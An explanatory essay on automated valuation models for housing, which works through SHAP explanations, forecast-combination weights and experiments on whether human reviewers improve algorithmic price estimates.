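# Whether human experts improve the valuations that algorithms make

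## How models value property and how people check them

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a property's price from its recorded features and past sales. Mortgage lenders use AVMs to judge whether a house is worth enough to cover the loan, tax authorities use them to assess homes in bulk, and websites such as Zillow and Redfin let anyone look up an estimate by address. Brown and Engler (2023), in *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models*, trace statistical models of land value back to at least 1922, with models of houses following in the 1970s and commercial products from the late 1980s, when computing became cheaper and property data easier to get.

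People check many of these valuations before anyone acts on them. These reviewers may be licensed appraisers, analysts at firms that buy houses, or clerks in assessors' offices. The usual argument for employing them is that property records are sometimes wrong. If the model's figure comes with an explanation, a reviewer who knows the property can find and correct the error, which improves both the current valuation and the data for the next model. *Enhancing Explainable AI Land Valuations Reporting for Consistency, Objectivity, and Transparency* (2025) makes the professional version of this argument, that valuers owe their clients a duty of care and cannot validate a model whose data and methods are hidden from them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on several separate conditions, which can be shown with the example of a single house.

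### From regression to boosted trees

An automated valuation model (AVM) is trained on a list of past sales. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which each entry pairs a property's features (size, number of rooms, coordinates, distance to amenities) with its price. Training searches for the function of these features that predicts prices with the least error, often measured as the squared difference between the predicted and actual price.

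Linear regression, the oldest such function, multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Ellens and Hosseinian, in *Localized Explainability for Machine Learning Valuation Models*, a talk from the body that assesses Ontario's 5.6 million properties, give a toy example in which the value is 625 times the total area minus 1,600 times the age. Anyone can check that by hand. But a fixed amount per bathroom means that a second bathroom adds as much to a cottage as to a mansion, unless an analyst adds a term for that combination of features. Stang, Krämer and colleagues (2022), in *From human business to machine learning*, counted roughly 206,000 pairwise terms that someone would have to consider for 36 variables in 327 German districts.

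Boosted decision trees can learn how the value of one feature depends on another without an analyst specifying the relationship. A decision tree sorts homes by yes-or-no questions (more than 1,500 square feet? more than one bathroom?) and assigns one value to each final group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A question about bathrooms can follow one about floor area, so the value of a bathroom can vary with the size of the house. The resulting model is harder to inspect because it has no short formula.

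### Measuring the error

For a single home, the percentage error is the gap between the estimate and the price, divided by the price. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of that error over many homes. The median error is the size that half of the homes' errors fall below, and the share within 10% is the proportion of homes with an error smaller than 10%. Stang and colleagues report all three measures for four methods, which they tested on each quarter of 2020 after training on all earlier data.

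| Method | MAPE | Median error | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar homes | 21.3% | 16.2% | 32.7% |
| Linear regression | 17.4% | 13.1% | 39.4% |
| Regression with curves in place of straight lines | 16.5% | 12.0% | 42.7% |
| Boosted trees | 14.7% | 10.8% | 46.7% |

The mean exceeds the median in every row because a few very bad valuations pull it up. A reviewer who catches only these valuations will lower the MAPE but barely move the median. None of the three measures shows whether a valuation was too high or too low, although Stang and colleagues point out that a lender loses more from an overvaluation than from an undervaluation.

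Error rates also depend heavily on which homes are counted. Zillow put the median error of its estimate, the Zestimate, at 1.83% for homes on the market in July 2025 and at 7.01% for all others. About 95% of the listed homes came within 10% of the sale price, compared with 63% of the unlisted ones. By August 2026 the medians were 1.78% and 7.20%, according to *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (2026), an estate agent's guide. Most of the gap is probably due to the model having more information about listed homes. It uses the listing data, and an asking price is a strong clue to the selling price.

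Sale prices are an imperfect measure of market value. *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026) adopts a definition of market value as what a property could fetch on an open market, whereas a sale price is what one buyer paid one seller on a particular day. The seller may have been in a hurry or related to the buyer. Someone also has to decide which prices count as evidence. Zillow, for example, does not count sales within a family as full-value sales, and it excludes foreclosure resales because they tend to go at a steep discount. Even a perfect valuation would show some error, because two identical houses can sell for different sums. A widely read online estimate may also move the sale price closer to it.

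Stang and colleagues compared each method's estimates with values assigned by a bank's appraisers, not with sale prices. Their table therefore shows how closely each method reproduces professional opinion, including any mistakes the appraisers shared. Sale prices are noisy, but they have one large advantage for testing people and models together, because each price reflects the judgment of a buyer who had to pay it.

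### One house, worked through

Take an invented regression model:

value = $60,000 + $150 × square feet + $25,000 × bathrooms + an amount for the neighbourhood

The average home in the model's data has 1,600 square feet, 2.2 bathrooms and a neighbourhood amount of zero, so the average prediction is $355,000. The house under review has 1,800 square feet, one recorded bathroom and a neighbourhood amount of $20,000. The model values it at $375,000.

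The estimate comes with a breakdown into SHAP values, which are the amounts that each feature adds to or subtracts from the average prediction. Added to the average, these amounts give the exact prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP values, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between this home's value for that feature and the average. This house has 1.2 fewer bathrooms than average, so the deduction is $30,000.

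The reviewer has been inside and knows that there are two bathrooms. The reviewer changes the record, and the model recomputes.

| | One bathroom on record | Two bathrooms on record |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $355,000 | $355,000 |
| Floor area | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Bathrooms | −$30,000 | −$5,000 |
| Neighbourhood | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Model's value | $375,000 | $400,000 |

The correction raises the value by $25,000, not by the $30,000 that the breakdown showed as a deduction. The deduction compared the home with an average of 2.2 bathrooms, but the correction added only one bathroom. A reviewer who added the whole deduction back would raise the value by $5,000 too much. This mistake is easy to make because the usual chart of SHAP values does not show the average it measures against. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) illustrates this fault with house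 prices from King County, Washington.

The deduction in the invented example is also on the large side. In Ellens and Hosseinian's Ontario tables, a house with 3.5 bathrooms where 1.5 is typical gains 3.8% for the extra two, and another house gains 1.4% for an extra half bathroom. A wrong bathroom count would often change the valuation less than it does in the example, which would make the error harder to notice.

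With boosted trees the arithmetic needs another step, since the penalty for a single bathroom depends on the size of the house. Leave the neighbourhood aside and suppose that the average prediction is again $355,000. For homes of this floor area it is $385,000, for homes with one bathroom $335,000, and for homes with both features $350,000. Reveal the area first, and area receives +$30,000 and bathrooms −$35,000. Reveal the bathrooms first, and they receive −$20,000 and area +$15,000. The SHAP value is the average over the possible orders: −$27,500 for bathrooms and +$22,500 for area. For any number of features n, the amount for feature i is

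φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a way to compute the exact answer quickly for tree models. One consequence for the reviewer is that correcting the bathroom count can move the floor-area line too.

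Lundberg and Lee proved that this rule alone satisfies three conditions: the amounts sum to the prediction, an absent feature receives nothing, and a feature never receives less when its contribution grows. But the proof takes v as given, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, and somebody has to choose it. An analyst can fill in an "unknown" floor area from all homes, or only from homes that resemble the one being valued in their other features. Using the same model and prediction for one King County house of 1,360 square feet, Xu and colleagues got a deduction for floor area of $97,000 by the first method and $316,000 by the second. They propose comparing the house with one similar home, so that the reviewer can see what each amount refers to. The Ontario assessors use a typical home from the same neighbourhood.

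### Four claims

The case for human review now comes apart into four claims:

1. The explanation exposes the error.
2. The reviewer notices it.
3. The change brings the value closer to the price.
4. The corrected record improves the next model.

SHAP values expose errors in a property's record less reliably than the worked example suggests. A SHAP value shows how far a feature moved the prediction, not whether the record is right. A house that really has one bathroom gets the same $30,000 deduction. If the house in the example had four bathrooms but the record listed two, the bathroom line would show −$5,000, too little for anyone to notice, although the valuation would be $50,000 too low by the model's own prices.

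Reviewers can also see errors that are not there. Suppose 50 of 1,000 property records have the wrong number of bathrooms. A reviewer who finds half of these errors corrects 25 valuations, but if the same reviewer wrongly changes just 4% of the 950 accurate records, that makes 38 valuations worse.

Even a true correction can make a valuation less accurate. Zillow tells owners that updating the facts about a home will make its estimate more accurate, though not necessarily higher. If the invented house sells for $410,000, the correction reduces the error from 8.5% to 2.4%. But if the second bathroom is a damp closet with a shower and the house sells for $380,000, the correction raises the error from 1.3% to 5.3%. A similar problem can arise when the records for a whole neighbourhood leave out second bathrooms. Past sale prices there already include the value of those bathrooms, so the model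 will have attributed their value to the neighbourhood. If an owner then corrects the record for one house, the model counts its second bathroom twice.

A corrected record can enter the next model's training data only once it has a price. How the correction then affects the retrained model is a separate problem.

### Four ways of joining person and model

The reviewer of the invented house made an *input correction*, which means changing a wrong fact and letting the model recompute the value. The Zestimate works this way. Since 2015, the estimate has updated immediately when an owner edits the number of bathrooms or the floor area, a change that previously took up to several weeks to appear, according to Zillow (2015). Nobody can alter the estimate for a particular home by hand. Reviewers can therefore correct the facts but not how the model prices them, though an owner can still choose to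 correct only the mistakes that lower the estimate.

An *override* replaces the model's value with the reviewer's own figure. It allows the reviewer to use more knowledge than an input correction does, but also to introduce more error. The most important knowledge is private information, meaning facts relevant to the value that the reviewer knows but the model does not receive. The second bathroom was private information until the reviewer typed it in. The record may have no field for a smell of damp or a neighbour's plan to open a bar, in which case the reviewer cannot add it through an input correction. As models take in more data, less information remains private. Brown and Engler describe AVM providers that have begun to use photographs to rate a home's condition, which previously only a visitor could judge.

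*Averaging* combines the two figures by a formula, for instance half of each. The combination is more accurate than either figure alone if the two sets of errors meet a certain condition. Averaging works best when the reviewer has not yet seen the model's value, because a number people have already seen pulls their own estimates toward it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a reviewer working alone would have valued the invented house at $410,000. Averaging that with the model's original $375,000 gives $392,500. If the same reviewer saw the $375,000 first, they might settle on $385,000, and the average would drop to $380,000. The model's figure would then count twice, because it would also have influenced the reviewer's estimate.

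The remaining arrangement is *sending only some cases to a person*. One reason for it is the supply of appraisers. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025) notes that the average appraiser in the United States is over 50 and that fewer people are entering the trade. The other reason is that models value some homes well and others badly. Brown and Engler report that HouseCanary, which sells AVMs, has estimated that only 40% of homes suit valuation by an AVM alone. One way to choose which homes go to a person is by the model's stated uncertainty. Zillow publishes a range with each estimate. In its own example, the value is $260,503 and the range runs from $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13% below the value to 18% above it. A lender could send every home with a range that wide to an appraiser.

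This filter can miss errors because the range comes from the same record as the value. If the record omits a bathroom, the range may not widen, so a confident valuation based on a wrong fact can escape review. Reviewing some valuations at random catches some of these errors. American mortgage lenders that use AVMs must now do random testing under a rule that six federal agencies adopted and that took effect on 1 October 2025 (FHFA, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, 2024). The National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* lists random sample testing and reviews among the rule's requirements, along with protection against data manipulation.

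## When two valuations combined are better than one

Averaging a model's value with a reviewer's can be more accurate than using either one alone because their errors differ. Suppose the invented house sells for $390,000. The model's $375,000 is $15,000 too low and the reviewer's unaided $410,000 is $20,000 too high, but the average, $392,500, is off by $2,500. If the house sells for $420,000 instead, both values are too low, and the average is off by $27,500, compared with $10,000 for the reviewer alone. Over many homes, the gain from averaging depends on how often the two errors are in the same direction. Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person and a model together make smaller errors than the better of the two alone.

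### The best weights

Bates and Granger solved the general problem of combining two forecasts in 1969, using forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Their paper, reprinted as Granger (2001), *The Combination of Forecasts*, objected to the habit of discarding the worse of two forecasts, because it nearly always contains some independent information. It may be based on facts that the better forecast leaves out. For example, a reviewer may know about a second bathroom that the model doesn't include. Or it may relate the same facts to the outcome differently, such as when a reviewer thinks the model puts too high a price on bathrooms. Bates and Granger cautioned that combining forecasts that differ in this second way does not always improve on the better one.

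Assume that neither party values homes too high or too low on average. Let m be the standard deviation of the model's percentage errors (the square root of their average square) and r that of the reviewer's. For errors that follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAPE. The correlation ρ is 0 if one party's error gives no hint of the other's, and 1 if the two always move in step. A combined value that gives weight w to the model and 1 − w to the reviewer has an error with the variance (the squared standard deviation)

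w²m² + (1 − w)²r² + 2w(1 − w)ρmr

As w goes from 0 to 1, this expression traces a U-shaped curve from r² to m². The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* find the bottom of the curve by setting its slope to zero, which gives

w = (r² − ρmr) / (m² + r² − 2ρmr)

Take a model error of 10%, a reviewer error of 12% and a correlation of 0.3. Then ρmr is 36, and the model's weight is (144 − 36) / (100 + 144 − 72), or 0.63. The variance falls to 76.2 and the error to about 8.7%. For the invented house, these weights give about $388,000. Other correlations give very different results:

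| Correlation | Best weight on the model | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 9.9% | 10.7% |

At a correlation of 0.9, equal weighting is worse than using the model alone. The best weights still give a tiny gain, but only because the reviewer's weight is −0.29. With those weights, the invented house is valued at $365,000, which is lower than both the model's figure and the reviewer's, and most lenders would not want to explain that to a borrower. The negative weight makes sense because a reviewer whose errors exaggerate the model's has probably gone too far in the same direction, so the price is likely to lie on the other side of the model's figure.

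*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the general condition for both of two forecasts to get positive weights: the correlation between their errors must be below the smaller error divided by the larger. In the example, the limit is 10/12, or 0.83. For a reviewer with an error of 25%, the limit is 0.4, so even a poor valuer can help if their errors are only weakly correlated with the algorithm's. With no correlation at all, that reviewer would get a weight of 14% and bring the combined error down to 9.3%.

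Equal weighting has a stricter limit. If the model's error is 10% and the reviewer's is 12%, a simple average beats the model only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. If the reviewer's error is more than 1.73 times the model's, the average is worse than the model even when their errors are unrelated.

The errors of real valuers and models are probably quite correlated, because appraisers and AVMs both start from recent sales nearby. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) make the same point about forecasts generally in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research. Ideally two forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth, but they rarely do because forecasters mostly use overlapping information and similar methods.

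### Estimating the weights

A lender doesn't know the true values of m, r and ρ. The lecture notes give the usual remedy, a regression on past sales. For each sale, the lender subtracts the reviewer's figure from the price and then from the model's figure. The model's weight is the multiple of the second difference that best predicts the first across all the sales. If the model or the reviewer is consistently too high or too low, a regression with separate weights and a constant term removes the bias.

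Weights estimated this way have a poor record. Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average does better than weights that ought to be optimal, a result they call the "forecast combination puzzle". Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the Bates-Granger weights' empirical performance as poor. Claeskens and colleagues explain that estimating the weights introduces error, which usually adds to the variance of the combination. The proof that the best combination is at least as good as either forecast treats the weights as fixed, so it does not account for this error.

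In the worked example, at a correlation of 0.3, equal weights give an error of 8.9% and the best weights give 8.7%, so estimating the weights can help only a little. That small gain disappears if the estimated weight is typically off by more than 0.13. Under the regression's standard assumptions, estimating the weight that accurately takes roughly 30 past sales with both valuations. A lender with thousands of files can estimate one weight for its reviewers as a group, but a separate weight for a reviewer with a dozen recorded sales would be mostly noise.

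### Choosing instead of averaging

A reviewer who can override the model often chooses between the two valuations for each house instead of averaging them. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no way of choosing can beat a benchmark that always takes the valuation closer to the price, which is nearly true by definition. An average can sometimes beat that benchmark, because when one valuation is too high and the other too low, their average may be closer to the price than either.

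That benchmark is much stricter than the usual one, which compares the pair's average error with the average error of the better party. A reviewer who is good at picking the closer figure does very well against the usual benchmark. If the two valuations have errors of 10% and 12% that follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, always picking the closer figure would reduce the error to 6.8%, compared with 8.7% for the best fixed-weight blend. But the reviewer has to know which figure is closer. If the wrong choices fall at random, the reviewer must choose correctly about 65% of the time to match the model alone, and about 80% of the time to match the blend.

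### Counting shared evidence twice

In practice most reviewers see the model's value and then settle on a number, weighting the two valuations in their heads. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one way this goes wrong. Suppose a sale across the street has raised both the model's value and the reviewer's estimate. The reviewer sees that the two agree and becomes more confident, although the agreement comes from a single sale. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. The reviewer in their model combines the two figures as if they were independent, but is otherwise ideal and knows exactly how accurate each party is.

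The model treats knowledge as a pool of equally informative clues, some of which the reviewer has, some the machine, and some both. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the reviewer already has. If the reviewer has no prior view of the price, and T stands for 1/m² + 1/r², the variance of the reviewer's final error is

1/T + 2λ/(m²T²)

The first term would be the whole variance if the two figures were independent. The second is the variance added by their overlap, including the double counting.

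In this framework, a correlation of 0.3 between errors of 10% and 12% corresponds to an overlap of 25%. A reviewer who ignores the overlap gives the model a weight of 0.59 instead of the optimal 0.63, which raises the combined error by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Double counting does more harm as the model improves. If the model's error is 7% and the overlap is the same, a reviewer who ignores the overlap ends up with an error of 7.1%, slightly worse than the model alone, while the best weights would give 6.9%.

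Amin and colleagues derive the point at which the person should step aside. With no prior view of the price, it comes when the model's precision (one divided by its variance) exceeds the reviewer's by a factor of

(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ

For a reviewer with an error of 12%, that works out as follows:

| Overlap | Required precision, relative to the reviewer's | The model does better alone if its error is below |
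|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 times | 5.0% |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 7.3% |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 9.4% |
| 75% | 1.2 times | 10.9% |

A sufficiently inaccurate model can also make the reviewer less accurate than they would be without it, if the overlap exceeds one half. At 75% overlap, this happens to the same reviewer when the model's error is above 17%. If the reviewer also has a sensible prior idea of prices, the pair is never more accurate than both the reviewer alone and the model alone once the overlap passes a threshold somewhere between 50% and 100%.

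Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap in a given field stays roughly constant as models improve, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool, in about the same proportions. The overlap changes when the pool of clues changes. For example, when an AVM starts to analyze photographs, the overlap grows if reviewers already use the clues they contain.

These results are theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work. Real reviewers are unlikely to know their own accuracy, let alone the model's. The threshold exists only because people neglect the correlation. A reviewer who weighted the evidence correctly would never make the result worse on average, however good the model became. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training models to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the reviewer already knows.

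### The experimental record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

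On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (g = 0.64), though Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in this second figure but not in the first. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54).

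In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

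Two features of this record limit its use to a lender. About 85% of the effects come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. A valuation is a number, so a reviewer can settle on a figure between their own and the model's, which is impossible when the options are "fake" and "genuine". The AI systems are also old. Models have improved a great deal since June 2023, so more tasks today probably fall into the group where adding a person made the results worse.

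Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the human and AI performed together.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers, some of which involve predicting house prices, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and offer a reason. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which they did. When people received explanations without this feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the human and the algorithm alone (g of −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was +0.30, but it rests on only 24 effects and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so the studies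 that provided it may differ in other ways too.

The idea is still plausible, because people can hardly learn when an explanation signals a mistake if they never find out which valuations were wrong. Property reviewers may wait months for a sale price, or years if the owner is only refinancing. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

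### Letting a formula do the combining

The results are better when people and machines judge separately and a formula combines their answers. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this for two tasks. In one, people and image classifiers identified objects in distorted photographs. In the other, neuroscientists and language models tried to tell a study's real abstract from a copy with altered results. A regression fitted to past cases determined how much weight to give each party's answer, scaled by that party's confidence in the case.

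Adding a person to a team of machines improved the team every time, even though most of the classifiers, and all the language models, were more accurate than the people. A language model gained more from a human partner than from a second language model, because the same cases tended to be difficult for different models. Yáñez and colleagues give two conditions for success. The team members must make mistakes on different cases, and their confidence must be calibrated, meaning that they are right more often when they are more confident. When the researchers removed confidence from the neuroscience task, human-machine teams no longer reliably beat teams of machines, but removing it from the image task did no harm.

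Yáñez and colleagues chose models only slightly better than the people, because people may have nothing to add to a much better model. Those models, from the Llama 2 family, are now several generations old. The principle is more likely to carry over to valuation than the size of the gain is. If an AVM's reported error on an unusual house is 20% instead of 10%, while the reviewer's remains 12% and the correlation between their errors stays at 0.3, the model's best weight drops from 0.63 to 0.18, an adjustment that a fixed weight would not allow.

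### Gains on average and gains for each person

People can also add something when they see the machine's advice first. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants play a classroom game in which they ordered stock for a shop over many periods. The score was profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. Each participant was to play three products, each under a different arrangement, in random order.

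| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order did better than either people without the language model or the language model without a person, beating the stronger of the two by 10.2%. The people without the language model still had the formula's advice. People who could only offer occasional guidance added nothing, so the gain depended on how the work was divided.

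Reviewers who work with a model can have a lower average error than either the model or the reviewers alone, even if no individual reviewer beats both the model and their own unaided result. For example, a valuation model might have an average error of 10%, and two equal groups of reviewers might have errors of 8% and 14%. If the weaker group copies the model and the stronger group ignores it, their errors become 10% and 8%. The average is then 9%, which is lower than the model's 10% and the reviewers' original 11%, but the weaker group has only matched the model and the stronger group has not improved. Baek and colleagues call this improvement in the average "population-level complementarity". They use "individual-level complementarity" for cases where a person, with the machine's help, beats both their own unaided result and the machine's.

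Individual gains can't be observed because each person plays a given product only once, either with the language model or without it. But comparing the two groups gives a minimum for the share of people who gained. Each score in the group without the model is first replaced with the model's own score if that is higher. If 80% of the resulting scores fall below some level, and only 20% of the scores achieved with the model's help do, then at least 60% of people must have gained. The minimum share was 60% for one product, 30% for another and 36% for the third. Others may have lost. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products, and for another the estimate was slightly negative.

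The same caution applies to averages over homes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that particular groups can lose even when there is an overall gain, and that the usual measure ignores what the gain costs. Reducing a valuation error from 10% to 8.7% may justify an appraiser's fee on a large loan but not on a small one. The measure also requires the eventual price, so no one can tell at the time of a valuation whether the combination is helping.

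Baek and colleagues also found that many players departed from the language model's advice just after a jump in demand, or because they knew that a blazer sells better in autumn than in summer. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the system kept counting them as stock in transit, so the formula ordered too little. The language model didn't always account for this, and the players ordered more than it advised. They were in effect correcting a wrong record, much as a reviewer does after finding a bathroom missing from a property's record, but the players saw actual demand after every order and could learn quickly whether their changes had helped.

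## New York apartments: does seeing inside a model help people catch its errors?

People have to notice an error in a valuation before they can correct it. The most direct test of whether seeing inside a model helps them notice is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with a model's help. Only some of those with a model could see its formula. The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data.

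### One model, four displays

The model was a linear regression based on sales between 2013 and 2015:

value = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw a model that used either two features or eight, with its coefficients (the amounts it adds for each bathroom, square foot and so on) either visible or hidden. The two-feature version used bathrooms and floor area. The eight-feature version kept the same coefficients for those and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and a school. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

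The researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same value after rounding to the nearest $100,000. With one exception, the four groups therefore got identical advice, and any difference in their estimates came from the display.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the sale price after each one. They then valued twelve new apartments without feedback. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

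Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, and the two-feature model's MAPE on them was 14.6%. The last two were included to test whether participants would catch the model's errors. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the model's formula gives $1,190,000. This apartment was the exception, because the eight-feature model's estimate was about $100,000 lower. The practice round had included a one-bedroom apartment of the same size with one bathroom, which sold for $849,000, so participants who remembered it had reason to doubt the model's figure.

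The other trap was an apartment the researchers made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model valued it at $1.5 million, which is almost certainly too much, though nobody knows what such an apartment would sell for. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Participants with the two-feature version even had an advantage over the model, because they could see that there was only one bedroom, and that version doesn't use the number of bedrooms.

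### What people did with the formula

People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. They said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant in the second experiment.

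On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's error less than people who could not, staying closer to its $1.5 million estimate. The published test statistics imply a small gap of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. The evidence from the real two-bathroom apartment is less clear. People who could see the coefficients estimated its price less accurately, but their average distance from the model's value did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

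On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have done better by copying its estimates. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with a model were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people who had never seen it. In both cases, their accuracy fell between the model's and that of people without a model, as happens when people move part of the way toward whatever figure they see.

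To beat both, participants would have had to copy the model on ordinary apartments and largely ignore it on the traps. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a later study of the same problem, starts from the hypothesis that people adjust a model's predictions by similar amounts for ordinary and unusual cases, although the unusual ones need larger adjustments. People may even adjust less for unusual cases. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, described in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on a model more when a case was unlike its training data, where it performed worse.

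Participants in the first experiment who had never lived in New York may have had no idea what an apartment there should cost. For the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore divided all the prices by ten, to bring them close to ordinary American prices, and repeated the test with 750 new participants. The results were much the same, and the gap on the three-bathroom apartment was larger.

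### Estimating first

In the third experiment, a thousand new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's value, and gave a final estimate. This time, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its errors on the trap apartments about as well as people who couldn't.

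The researchers also measured how far each person moved from their own estimate toward the model's. People moved about as far for the simple visible model as for the eight-feature hidden one, and the distance was similar when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a "human expert".

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who have to produce their own estimate look harder at the apartment and are more likely to notice an odd layout. The third experiment also changed the number people had in front of them when they gave their final answer, from their guess of the model's prediction to their own independent estimate. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula guessed well, so their guesses for the traps were far too high and may have anchored their final answers.

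In a pilot for this experiment, people estimated each apartment's price just before they saw the model's value for it. People who could see the model's simple formula gave first estimates closer to the model's values than other people did. They had apparently learned the formula's price for a bathroom from earlier apartments and started using it. To keep first estimates independent, the researchers had to collect them all before mentioning the model. A lender cannot do that with a reviewer who used the same model yesterday, so estimating first probably gives less protection over time if the formula is visible.

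### Warning people about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature model and added a second invented trap, an apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model values at $1,140,000. Half of the participants saw a red notice above each trap stating that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account.

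People who saw the notice moved further from the model's values on both traps, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Among people who didn't see it, those with visible coefficients again corrected less than those with hidden ones. Among people who did, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

The table gives the results for the three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, which appeared in all four experiments. The last column shows how much less people corrected the model when they could see its coefficients, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

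| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Shortfall with visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, then see it | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate all prices before hearing of the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no notice | 397 | See the model's prediction without guessing it | 0.37 |
| 4, with notice | 403 | The same, with a notice about the layout | 0.00 |

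For the 350-square-foot apartment, the shortfall was 0.35 without the notice and 0.16 with it. The second figure is consistent with either no remaining effect or a modest one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation: people who are busy reading coefficients fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. This would explain why the harm goes away when they see a notice about it. Some of the data from ordinary apartments also fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients had the most to read and made the largest errors of anyone with a model.

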